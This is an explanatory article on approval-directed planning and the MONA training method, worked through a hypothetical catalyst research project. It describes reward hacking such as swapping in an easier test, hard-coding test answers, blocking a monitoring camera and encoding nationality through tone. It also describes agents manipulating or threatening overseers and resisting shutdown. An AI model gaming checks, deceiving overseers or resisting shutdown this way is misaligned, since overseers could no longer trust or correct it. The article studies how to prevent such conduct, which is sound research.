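# Approval-Directed Planning for Long Projects

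## What approval-directed planning is

In approval-directed planning, an AI system working on a long project always picks the next step that an overseer would rate highest. It is not trained or told to maximize the project's eventual result. The overseer is the person, team or assisted system (such as a person working with AI helpers) whose judgement decides whether a proposed step goes ahead. Approval is the rating the overseer gives a step before anyone knows its results.

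Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend), proposed the underlying idea in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. At the time, most writing on AI safety was about how to give such machines the right goals.

### Who decides what comes next

Developers can get long work out of AI systems without giving any of them a long-range aim by dividing the work into pieces. OpenAI described one such method, iterated amplification, for tasks too large for a person to perform or judge whole. It assumes that a person can identify the smaller parts of a given piece of the task. In OpenAI's example, defending a network breaks into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest parts are questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file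 looks suspicious, and the person coordinates how the answers are put together. An AI system that carries out one short subtask like this and has no role in directing the project is a worker.

The tasks in a research project can't all be listed on the first day, as servers and routers can, because results keep changing what is worth doing and sometimes change the question. The project therefore needs a planner to read the workers' results and choose what they do next. A step is the unit of work that the planner proposes, the overseer rates, and the workers carry out before the next rating. The project record carries over from one step to the next, and contains the written plan, the findings so far, and the reasons for earlier choices.

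A person could do the planner's job and sometimes should. But people are slower and more expensive than the workers, and a project with thousands of small decisions would spend most of its time waiting for their answers. If an AI system does the planning instead, the obvious way to build it is to reward it for how the project turns out.

Training the planner on the project's final score brings back the problem that splitting up the project was meant to avoid. Each worker may run for only an hour and pursue only its subtask, but the planner above them has the whole project to work with and is trained to raise one number. That training credits an early step with any effect it has on the final score, including effects that come from changing how people measure the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that longer tasks make oversight harder because the agent gets chances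 to tamper with oversight tools, has more decisions to combine, and can reach situations that people know less well.

### The catalyst project

Suppose a laboratory wants AI workers to find out why its catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, loses activity with use. The workers prepare samples, run them in a measuring cell, read the literature and analyse the data, and a planner tells them what to do next. At the end, the laboratory will judge the project by treating a catalyst as the workers' explanation recommends and checking whether it passes an activity test.

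By week three the project record holds a series of measurements that show the activity falling, and no explanation that fits all of them. The planner can now propose one of these steps:

- (A) repeat the measurement on a fresh sample;
- (B) test a new explanation, a leak in the measuring cell;
- (C) replace the activity test with an easier one.

Step A is dull and may only confirm what is already on record, though it would expose a bad sample. Step B could overturn the project, because if gas is escaping from the cell, a good catalyst will look weak, and the workers may have spent two weeks explaining a fall in activity that never happened. Step C may be justified, since an easier test could also be quicker and let the workers run more samples. But it also makes the project more likely to end in a pass, whether or not anyone has understood the catalyst.

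### Choosing by approval and choosing by outcome

Christiano described his idea as a procedure for an agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, Christiano expresses the same rule as maximizing a function V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider action *a* to be good "upon reflection".

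Write s for the present situation, including the project record, and a for a possible step. An approval-directed planner takes the step that maximizes

E[ R(s, a) ],

where R is the rating the overseer would give on reflection. An outcome-directed planner picks steps by how much it expects them to raise the project's final measured result, so it takes the step that maximizes

E[ U(final result) | s, a ],

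where U is the measure of success. The expectations cover different things. In the approval rule the planner is uncertain about what the overseer would say. In the outcome rule it is uncertain about what the world will do, all the way to the end of the project.

The overseer still cares about outcomes. Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another when he expects it to have better consequences, and a sensible overseer of the catalyst project will ask where each step is likely to lead. Expected consequences therefore affect the choice of step through the overseer's forecast, and the planner's own forecast matters only insofar as it helps predict the rating. Both rules pick the same step when the planner and overseer expect the same consequences and want the same thing. They pick different steps when the planner sees a route to a high score that the overseer does not see or would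 not want.

Step C is such a route. An outcome-directed planner has a reason to choose it once it works out that an easier test raises the chance of a pass. An approval-directed planner has to ask what the overseer would think of changing the test in week three, given no explanation. An overseer who thinks it over will probably prefer A or B, but a careless one may like the time saved.

An approval-directed planner is different from one that tries to please its overseer. Suppose the laboratory built a planner to maximize the overseer's satisfaction on the project's last day. That planner would still be outcome-directed, since its goal is to produce a state of mind in a person, and it could raise its score by misleading that person. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a post from 2026, explains the difference with an argument from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent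 that maximizes a human's later evaluation has reason to manipulate the human. But if the human as he is now evaluates the plan, a plan to brainwash him scores badly, because he has not yet been brainwashed. The post compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest and admires a friend who prizes honesty. He will not want to win the friend's praise by a trick, even one that might well work on the friend later, because the friend he imagines while deciding is appalled by it.

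Approval-directed planning also changes what an agent does when someone wants to stop work. Arbital considers an agent that has strong instructions to turn off but believes it could serve its users better by carrying on. That belief gives an agent aiming at a later result a reason to resist, but an approval-directed agent shuts down if the user rates shutting down highest. It likewise stops work on the catalyst if the laboratory decides in week three to drop it. Users, not the agent, decide whether to make exceptions where the agent has good information.

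Approval-directed planning also has an advantage in research, where nobody can write down a good measure of success at the outset. An outcome-directed planner needs U before it can choose anything. The catalyst project's U includes a treated catalyst that passes a test, which would be irrelevant if the cell turned out to leak. An approval-directed planner needs only a judgement of the currently available steps, which the overseer can make from the existing record.

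Arbital argues that an overseer needs to know far less to judge a step well than to judge a whole future. In its example, an AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. People could find out which one with enough reflection, but to get the right choice from an approval-directed system, they need only work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the system knows and how long it has to think. Likewise, the overseer of the catalyst project does not need to know why the catalyst fails. The overseer only has to judge, on the evidence the planner has, whether looking for a leak is a better use of the week than repeating a measurement. This is still demanding, because the evidence has to reach the overseer in a form the overseer can follow.

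The line between judging a step and judging an outcome is less clear than the formulas suggest. Another of Christiano's essays uses a chess move as an example. A player can have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (not losing the bishop), the result of the game, the respect that winning would bring to a research team, or living a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be narrower, applying to single steps in the thinking that produces the move. Christiano says there that he does not know which differences along this scale are important. For a working planner, the boundary is partly a design choice. An overseer can rate a step like "look for a leak", but "find out what is wrong with the catalyst" is most of the project, and approving it would leave the planning to the planner.

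### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano noted from the start that the quality of approval-directed decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In the catalyst project, if the planner never thinks of a possible leak, it won't propose step B, and the overseer will have nothing to rate. If the planner does think of a leak but the overseer can't see why it would matter, B gets a low rating and the workers repeat the measurement.

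This is a rule of thumb, and much depends on what "Hugh's ability" means. The definition refers to the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, so the relevant ability is judging a proposal with time to think, not coming up with it. An imitation learner, as Arbital defines it, takes the action the user would tell it to take. An overseer who has never thought of a leak would not order a leak test, so a good imitation of that overseer would not run one either. If an approval-directed planner proposes the test, however, the same overseer may see the point at once. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this difference when they write that evaluating plans is easier in practice than generating and carrying them out. They hold that their method can therefore go beyond imitation and even reach superhuman performance.

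The gap has limits. Arbital concedes that systems in this family "only have as much foresight as the user", and that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of the systems they use. Christiano asks only that users be within striking distance. He says it is fine if a person takes a few days to understand and evaluate a decision the system makes in a few seconds, and the person may use other AI systems to do so.

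Even then, an overseer will fail to recognize some good steps. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would make such a move hard or impossible to reach. The 2026 post makes the same point with a hypothetical AI system that is working on futuristic nanotechnology and wonders about "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A stand-in for today's supervisor cannot rate that idea because today's supervisor doesn't know what the words mean. One reader replied that the system must have built the concept out of others, which may be easier to explain. That seems right in many cases, but it would be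 rash to rely on it in all of them.

How much we lose by limiting a planner to ideas its overseer can follow depends on how far we can trust the final score. In Go, winning is the whole goal, so a program that optimizes for it can only surprise its makers pleasantly. In the catalyst project, the score comes from a test that the planner can propose to change, so the limit rules out some good ideas but also some bad ones that nobody would have caught.

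### Predicting ratings and training on them

The name "approval-directed" covers two kinds of machine, and people who discuss it do not always say which they have in mind.

One kind predicts ratings at the moment of choice. It lists the candidate steps, estimates how the overseer would rate each one, and takes the step with the highest estimate. Christiano's Arthur works like this. For the catalyst project, the planner would hold a predicted rating for each of A, B and C, and an engineer could read them all and compare them with the ratings the overseer gives when asked. The planner needs predictions because there are too many plans for people to rate. As the 2026 post notes, a person going about the day considers several plans a second, and no one could hire enough people to rate an AI system's plans at that pace.

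The other kind is a policy, a learned rule that goes straight from a situation to an action, trained on ratings. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes one that Christiano thought programmers could write with the methods of the time, although he expected it to perform poorly. A learner proposes an action. The system usually just takes it, but with a small probability it sends a description to a human operator, who scores the action, with help from automated assistants if needed. Training pushes the learner towards the actions that would score highest if the operator reviewed them. Writing a note for later use and forgetting part of the history are also actions, and the operator scores them like any others. The overseer of a planner built this way would therefore score what it puts into the project record as well as the steps it proposes.

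Such a policy may output "test for a leak" without computing any ratings. The ratings shaped the policy during training, and experiments are needed to find out what it learned from them.

Christiano's 2014 essay described the predicting kind, and his later essays on Arbital recast the idea as a learner trained on occasional human scores. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues gave the idea a formal training objective and tested it under the name MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They cite the 2014 essay as setting out a similar conceptual target.

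MONA belongs to the trained kind. David Lindner, one of its developers, described it in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) as short-sighted training on forward-looking feedback, which rewards plans that people understand and think are good.

The two kinds of planner fail in different ways. A planner that searches through many candidates for the highest predicted rating will tend to find steps whose predicted rating is too high, or which the overseer really would rate too highly. More search makes this worse, even if the planner has learned only to predict. With a trained policy, the concern is what training instilled. Filan distinguishes bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour that a model has for other reasons and training never rewarded, and Lindner agreed that MONA is mostly about the rewarded sort. Farquhar and colleagues likewise claim only to remove an incentive, and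 allow that a policy might still pursue multi-step schemes that its training did not encourage. Anyone judging a planner for the catalyst project has to know which kind it is, because comparing predicted ratings with real ones will test a predictor but may reveal very little about a policy.

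## Choosing the step and how the overseer scores it

The overseer's ratings guide both kinds of planner. Before building either, a developer must decide how much work each rating covers, what the overseer may consider, and what the numbers mean.

### How large a step should be

Some kinds of work have a natural unit. Farquhar and colleagues give as examples a single turn of dialogue and a single HTTP call, which is one request to a web server. For them a step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that could change what it does next. Research has no such obvious unit, and the catalyst laboratory could ask its overseer to rate any of these:

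- one action, such as "close valve 3 and log the pressure for ten minutes";
- one subtask, such as "test the measuring cell for a leak" (step B);
- one milestone, such as "establish whether the fall in activity is real";
- the whole plan, from the leak test to the final activity test.

A larger unit leaves more of the work unexamined. An overseer who approves the milestone agrees to an aim that the workers could reach in several ways. They could repeat the measurements and test the cell. They could also finish sooner by discarding the samples that disagree with the rest and reporting that the fall is real. The overseer never approved discarding samples, but the procedure would not have required the workers to get approval for it.

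This is reward hacking, getting a high rating through behaviour the designer does not want, and it fits inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step when it requires at least two steps. Their method removes the incentive only for multi-step hacks, so merging four subtasks into a milestone can turn a hack the method would have discouraged into one it does not discourage. In their programming example, an agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. In the second step, it can write code that recognizes the expected test cases and returns stored answers. That takes no planning across steps, so short-sighted training does nothing to prevent it.

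They offer two rules for the upper limit. The step should be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. It should also be no larger than the biggest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately, because their case for the method assumes that people can usually catch a hack inside a single step. In the catalyst laboratory, the second rule is probably stricter. A worker can't do much damage in an afternoon at the measuring cell, but an overseer may become unable to follow a data analysis within hours. If the cell held a toxic gas, the first rule could be stricter. For a weak agent, both rules may allow quite long steps. For an agent with strongly superhuman abilities, the first rule may be very restrictive, and nobody knows where the limit would lie.

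Farquhar and colleagues tested how the limit changes in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world where the designers want an agent to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in more boxes and collect more reward. In one version, the researchers used four semi-translucent boxes and varied whether blocking the view took one, two or three of them. The more boxes it took, the further ahead training could count rewards before the agent learned to block the camera. They take this to mean that steps can also be larger when the hack is harder. A real builder won't know how hard the easiest hack is, so they advise a conservative estimate.

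Very small steps also have problems. The first problem is the time needed to rate them. Suppose the catalyst project has 40 subtasks a week, each made up of 100 actions, and each rating takes five minutes. Rating every subtask would take a little over three hours a week, while rating every action would take 333 hours, more than eight people could do in a normal working week.

A planner that predicts ratings avoids this problem. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the text of Christiano's 2014 essay, the overseer only has to be imagined, so he can examine decisions "at a very low level of detail". Instead of rating a chess program's final move, he might rate its choices about which lines of play to explore. Even if the program makes billions of small decisions a second, the imagined overseer can think hard about each, and Christiano expects the resulting system to be much smarter than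 the overseer. But the laboratory still has to use ratings from real people to teach the planner what the imagined overseer's ratings would be.

It is also harder to tell what a small step is for. Closing valve 3 is part of a leak test, but it could also be part of setting up an easier activity test, and an overseer who sees only the valve can't tell which. Below a certain size, steps can't be chosen by approval at all. Arbital points out that a program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. Working out whether the overseer approves of the move would require more moves, each needing its own check. Programs that pursue goals have the same limit, so this isn't an objection to approval in particular.

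The subtask looks like the best unit for the catalyst project. The overseer can see what a leak test is for, and its result comes back before anyone has to choose what to do next.

### Why rating a whole plan is different

The purpose of a step is easiest to see in a whole plan, but the way a planner finds a plan to propose is an objection to rating whole plans.

One reader of Christiano's essay imagined an overseer copied atom by atom into a powerful computer. The computer describes each option to the copy, the copy turns a dial to show approval, and the machine carries out the option with the highest reading. The reader concluded that this machine would find a sequence of actions that brainwashes the overseer into approving. According to the reply, this would happen only if the machine searched over sequences and had the overseer judge each as a whole. If it searches over individual actions,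 it can find only individual actions that the overseer likes. The reply also held that the harm comes from describing the sequence to the overseer, even if carrying it out would be harmless.

The top-rated option is likely to be more overrated when the planner chooses among whole plans than when it chooses one step at a time. Suppose the catalyst planner can think of ten candidate steps each week and the project has twelve weeks left. If it chooses step by step, it compares ten options at a time, 120 in all. If it chooses among whole plans, it has a trillion (10¹²) to compare. Suppose also that all the options are equally good and the overseer's errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest-rated of ten steps will then be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of a trillion plans by about seven. Real errors won't fit these assumptions exactly,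 and plans that share most of their steps will share most of their errors. No person would read a trillion plans, but a planner that predicts ratings might search many of them, and much of the winning plan's rating would then come from the overseer's errors.

A long plan also has a long description, which leaves more room for misleading emphasis or hidden assumptions. The overseer reads it once, before any of the work has happened. With step-by-step ratings, the overseer starts the second week knowing the first week's results, and can check any account of the cell against what the leak test found.

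Rating steps reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since a long enough search will also find single steps that the overseer misjudges. As a further defence, Christiano suggested extending approval to the planner's own thinking. In Arbital he argues that a planner which reasons only in ways the overseer endorses would not search for mistakes in the overseer's ratings, because the overseer would not endorse that search. A reader suspected that this would only move the errors down a level. The doubt seems fair, since an overseer can misjudge a piece of reasoning as easily as an experiment.

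Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, which involves a similar trade-off. The argument for short-sighted training still holds, but they warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. In the catalyst project, the overseer can hardly judge a leak test without hearing why anyone suspects a leak, but the explanation also gives the agent a chance to persuade the overseer.

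Step-by-step rating has its own weakness, because an overseer can approve every part of a change he would have rejected as a whole. Suppose the planner proposes a shorter activity test one week to save time. The next week it proposes leaving out the hottest run, which keeps damaging the seals. Later it suggests averaging over more samples, which is good practice. Each proposal is reasonable, but together they amount to step C, the easier test. Whether the planner has any reason to make such a series of proposals depends on how its developers trained it. The overseer can at least read the current plan alongside each proposal for context, while rating only the next step so that he doesn't approve the whole plan in advance.

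### What the rating may depend on

A good rating requires foresight about where a step will lead. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct that foresight and rank them by how much the rating depends on the outcome the agent achieves. More dependence generally raises the measured reward and reduces safety. Part of the higher reward may come from hacks, and the agent may find strategies that people struggle to understand, which is why safety falls. Here are the six in roughly decreasing order of safety, each applied to the proposal to test the cell for a leak.

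1. The overseer predicts how he would finish the project himself and asks whether the leak test would help him do it. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive. If he would not know what to do with the pressure readings, the test gets a low rating, however useful it would be to the planner.

2. The overseer predicts how useful the test will be if the planner carries on afterwards, without seeing what the planner does. He need not be able to analyse the readings. He needs only to see that a leak would undermine two weeks of measurements. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice, and they built the ratings in their main experiments this way.

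3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a team of vacuum engineers or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The engineers may see the value of a leak test that the overseer would have missed. But he now depends on what they chose to forecast. Traders who bet on whether the project ends in a pass will put a high price on the leak test if they think it helps, and a higher one on the easier activity test, which helps more. They have no reason to mention that this was not what the laboratory meant.

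4. After the leak test, the overseer finishes the project himself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and the result he gets becomes the test's rating. This rules out hacks that he would almost certainly never carry out. It doesn't rule out hacks that he might carry out without noticing. If the report on the leak test dwells on how slow the activity test is, he may switch to a quicker and easier one, get his pass, and so give the leak test a high rating.

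5. The planner finishes the project in a simulator, and the overseer bases the rating on what happens there. With a perfect simulator, the planner has much the same incentives as if its developers trained it on the final result. Real simulators leave things out, and the planner has no incentive to exploit what is missing. A simulator of the catalyst's chemistry might well leave out leaks too, in which case step B would look like a wasted week.

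6. The overseer lets the real project run to its end and works back from the final result to a rating for the leak test, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, and it has no safety benefit.

The important difference is between the first three items and the rest. In the first three, a step earns approval because someone expects it to help, although a hired forecaster may expect it to help in the wrong way. In the rest, someone plays the project forward and scores what happens, so a step can earn approval for an effect that nobody noticed. The sixth can hardly be called approval, since the rating comes after the results.

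Farquhar and colleagues therefore hold that a rating should not use direct observations of the action's results. This rule excludes several existing methods that automatically generate feedback on each step. Builders can still write a rating function by hand, train a model on people's preferences or scores, or have AI systems look for signs of sound reasoning in each step. A prediction market or an entire research project can also supply ratings for training, even if it would take far too long to guide work in progress.

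The rule lets the overseer consider the results of earlier steps, since they are part of the present situation. An overseer rating the leak test, for example, should know that the last three measurements disagreed. The rule excludes only the consequences of the leak test itself. Whether overseers may also learn from how past steps turned out, and so rate better next time, is a separate question.

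The 2025 method is stricter about hindsight than the 2014 idea. Arbital lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that the imagined overseer might use, along with powerful computers, many assistants and very long periods of time. An overseer who knows how a step turned out will surely make fewer mistakes about its value. But he will also give high marks to a step that worked for reasons he would dislike, if all he can see is that it worked. The rule makes the scores somewhat less accurate in order to keep those steps from earning approval.

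### When a frozen model supplies the rating

Most of that ranking is supported by argument rather than experiment, but Farquhar and colleagues tested one tempting shortcut. To keep an agent from setting up its own later moves, a developer might have a different, frozen model make those moves, one that training no longer changes. The frozen model finishes the job from where the agent stopped, and its result becomes the rating for the agent's step.

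They tried this on made-up loan applications. A language model first summarizes an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

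0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

and anything above that must come from nationality. When another language model rated the summaries by reading them, myopic training, in which only a step's own rating reinforces it, kept nationality out of the decisions.

The hidden use of nationality came back when the frozen model supplied the ratings. The frozen model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's rating. Training was still myopic, so the agent got no credit at the summary stage for its own later decision. It still learned to express nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to. The researchers confirmed that nationality was causing the decisions by changing only the nationality in an application.

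Freezing the second model removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own future self, as intended. But the frozen model still responds predictably to a discouraging summary, and the agent can learn to use that response as it would any other fact about its environment.

A second check suggests that this kind of hack needs little coordination. The researchers gave a frozen model summaries from agents at different stages of training. They then measured the gap between its reward and the reward each agent earned by making its own decisions, as a share of the agent's reward. For the agent trained with MONA, the gap was about 50%. Its summaries were neutral, so most of its success came from learning to decide well. For an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the gap started small and grew to a similar size. The researchers infer that this agent first found a trick that worked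 on an untrained reader and only later developed a better code between its own two steps. A rating from a frozen model rewards the early trick directly, and myopic training provides no way to detect this mistake.

The experiment covers one artificial two-step task, and a careful human might be harder to steer than a frozen language model. But the fourth construction on the list has the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as an example of it. The planner's notes can also influence a chemist who uses them to take over the catalyst project.

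Nobody has yet mapped the full range of constructions in a realistic setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a small start by comparing ratings from several sources in the world of boxes and cameras. One source was an oracle, which rated each move using exact knowledge of how the intended behaviour would continue, and others were noisy or deliberately faulty versions of it. The most realistic source was a learned overseer made of two models. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the rating was the first estimate minus the second.

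| Source of the training signal | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle ratings | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the run with the learned overseer lasted only 1,536 steps. The training runs behind the first two rows, which Heath took from data the original researchers had released, lasted about a million. In the short run, the agent usually managed neither the task nor the hack, and an agent that can barely push a box is a poor test of whether the ratings would stop it from blocking a camera. Heath describes the result as under-optimization and makes no broad claim for it. The trials do show that researchers can swap one source of ratings for another in the same environment, which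 a longer comparison would need.

### The scale and the bridge

After deciding what to rate and what to consider, the overseer still has to turn his judgement into a number. Arbital describes asking him how good an action is on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming that he understands the situation and has a few hours to answer. The limit is there because Christiano worries that someone who reflects for a very long time might end up with different priorities, which is unlikely to happen in a few hours.

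If the planner knows how the overseer will score each action, the scale hardly matters. The overseer can give the best action 1 and everything else 0, and the planner will take the best action. The scale matters when the planner is unsure of the scores, as Christiano shows with an example about a bridge.

Arthur, the planner, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he also thinks that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others. If the bridge is sound, the best action is to cross. If it isn't, the best action is to go another way. The ratings that Arthur expects are

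crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

going round: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

So Arthur crosses, although few people would accept a 1% chance of death to avoid a detour. The all-or-nothing scale reflects only which action is most likely to be best, not how bad the other possibility is. Arthur would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%.

Hugh knows more than Arthur, and he rates each individual bridge correctly. Even so, a policy trained on his ratings would go wrong in the same way. In a hundred crossings of bridges like this one, about 99 would get a rating of 1, so training would reinforce crossing.

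Arbital gives two corrections. Hugh can rate the decision on what Arthur knew when he made it, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe, and going round gets a rating of 1 whether or not the bridge would have held. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are, as far as he knows. A wrong crossing then gets a very bad rating, while needless caution lowers the rating only a little.

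The second correction needs some care with numbers. Let a safe crossing score 1 and a detour 0.95. If a collapse scores 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur still crosses. Hugh has to push the collapse below −4 before the detour wins, since

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−4) = 0.95.

If he has to stay between 0 and 1, he must instead raise the detour's rating above 0.99. That leaves almost the whole scale for disasters and puts the ordinary choices in the top hundredth, where a small rating error could reverse their order. A laboratory that asks for marks out of ten has the same problem, because ten marks are too few to show how much worse a ruined cell is than a wasted afternoon and still rank two sensible experiments.

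Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both corrections, which is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering. To rate a step by what the planner knows, the overseer has to find out what that is. In the catalyst project, the planner might suggest raising the pressure to make a small leak easier to find, with an estimated 1% chance of cracking the cell. An engineer who knows the cell will hold may want to approve. But given the planner's evidence, it would be better to look up the cell's pressure limit first, and the engineer should rate the proposal on that basis.

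In that example the ideal step may be to ask the engineer. Arbital recommends that when the stakes are high, the overseer sometimes make the planner consult him in person, even if the planner already predicts his answer correctly. A planner that does this will also ask when it is confident but wrong.

### Letting a second learner object

The overseer can't answer every question in person, so the builder has to decide which proposals reach him. Christiano's later essay on Arbital describes a protocol in which a human scores proposals occasionally and a second learner helps decide which ones. The first learner, the proposer, suggests actions, and the second, the challenger, can object to them.

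1. The proposer suggests an action. The system usually just takes it and moves on.
2. With a small probability, the system shows the proposal to the challenger first. If the challenger does not object, the system takes the action and the challenger scores 0.
3. If the challenger objects, the system calls in a person.
4. The person may start as many further approval-directed agents as she needs to find and weigh faults in the proposal. These assistants follow the same protocol in a more cautious form, in which every action they suggest goes to a challenger before they take it.
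5. The person gives the proposer 1 or −1 according to whether the action seemed a good proposal, and gives the challenger 1 or −1 according to whether the objection was appropriate.
6. The system drops the action and asks the proposer for a new one.

If the challenger thinks the person will uphold its objection with probability p, its expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for objecting and 0 for staying silent. It should therefore object whenever p is more than one half.

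This can save the person a lot of time. Suppose the catalyst planner makes 10,000 small decisions, the system shows one in a hundred to the challenger, and the challenger objects to one in ten of those. The person then scores ten proposals. One of them might be the easier activity test. The person asks an assistant whether the old test still works, learns that it does, and gives the proposer −1 and the challenger 1, and the planner must suggest something else.

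In this example, the system carries out 9,900 decisions without a challenger seeing them. The protocol trains the proposer to make good suggestions, but it does little to stop a bad one from being carried out. A laboratory that wanted protection from individual mistakes could use the assistants' cautious version for the planner too, at least for steps that could damage equipment or change the measure of success.

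A score of 1 or −1 is also too coarse for Christiano's second correction to the bridge problem, because the person cannot give anything lower than −1. It can still lead to the right choice, because the person judges whether each action is a good proposal and does not have to reserve the 1 for the best. A sensible detour earns 1 for certain, as long as she does not mark it down for being cautious. Crossing earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98 on average, even if she judges it by its outcome. The proposer then prefers the detour, but only by 0.02.

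Arbital lists three hopes that the protocol depends on. The first is that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them. Christiano admits that this is a lot to ask. Training a drone to fly well seems much easier than building one that can explain why a particular control movement suits the situation. Explaining is easier for a research planner, because people already write down the kind of reasons it would give for a leak test.

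The second hope is that a person with AI assistants can evaluate a proposal as if she were as capable as they are. She has no outside answer to check against, because the protocol is meant for tasks where a demonstration can't show whether the answer is right. If the laboratory could run the whole project and see whether it had understood the catalyst, it would not need anyone to judge the explanations.

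The third is that the proposer cannot learn to defeat the evaluation itself, for instance by finding useless actions that withstand criticism. Christiano distinguishes between attacks the protocol can recover from and attacks it can't. The challenger can rebut a deceptive argument, but it gets no chance to respond if the proposer threatens the person, or breaks into her computer and records an approval before she has consulted anyone. Running the evaluation will reveal some weaknesses that people can then fix, but this doesn't help where even a few failures would be too many.

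An earlier version of the protocol tried to guard against such attacks by having a slightly less intelligent filter check anything from either learner before the person read it. Christiano dropped the filter when he realized that the learners might implicitly communicate with it, in which case its limited intelligence wouldn't guarantee anything. He said this might be a bad omen of surprises to come. The frozen model in the loan experiment later produced a similar surprise.

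## Training a planner so that later rewards do not shape earlier steps

A developer can add the overseer's ratings to the project's final score and train the planner on the total. Many researchers already reward an AI system for its intermediate steps, which they call process supervision. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily prevent reward hacking if training still uses the final score to reinforce earlier steps. The system learns a process that looks good to the overseer and also raises the score, and a bad strategy that nobody has noticed can do both. Their method, MONA, keeps the ratings but stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

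### The two objectives

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. Number the present step 1 and the last step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the planner to take the step a₁ that maximizes

E[ r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + … + γ^(T−1) r(s_T, a_T) ].

Here s₁ is the present situation, and r(s₁, a₁) is the reward for taking step a₁ in it. The later terms are the rewards for the steps the same planner takes in the situations that follow. E is the average over everything that could happen. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 they count in full, and at γ = 0.9 each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9.

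If catalyst projects that switch to an easier test in week three tend to pass, ordinary training makes the planner more likely to switch, whether or not anyone knows why switching helped.

The MONA objective has only two terms:

rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁).

The first, rᴵ, is the instantaneous reward, which the step earns straight away. The second, rᴬ, is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the project's prospects. A leak test in week three earns nothing straight away, so only its approval counts. No reward from step 2 or later appears. Farquhar and colleagues say that the two terms can be hard to separate in practice, and that a developer may collect one number that covers both.

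The change to the training code is small. The agent works through the whole task as usual. Before updating the policy, the developer splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and gives the steps to a standard learning algorithm. The agent still encounters later situations and learns what to do in them. A catalyst planner may practice finishing a project whose test has already become easier, but it gets no credit in week three for making the test easier.

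Suppose the overseer gives steps A, B and C the ratings below. The next column shows how well the project later scores, on average, after each step. For simplicity, the project has only two rewards, the rating now and the measured success later, and γ = 1.

| Step | Approval now | Measured success later | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat the measurement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B: test the cell for a leak | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
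| C: use an easier activity test | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training favours C, with a total of 1.4, while MONA favours B, with a rating of 0.7. The overseer rated C lowest in both cases, but under ordinary training C's later success more than made up for the low rating.

To stop ordinary training from choosing C, the overseer would have to rate it below 0.3. To work out how low to go, he would need to know how much the easier test will raise the final score, and if he knew that, he would already have found the hack. Under MONA, he only has to rate some other step higher. Lindner told Filan he expects this by default, because the steps that set up a hack often look strange to someone who has the task in mind. An overseer who thinks "this is weird", without knowing what is wrong, will probably give a lower rating.

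MONA can still go wrong in this example. If the old activity test really was faulty, C may be the best step, but MONA will still train the planner to prefer B. If the overseer hurriedly rates C at 0.8, MONA will train the planner to choose C.

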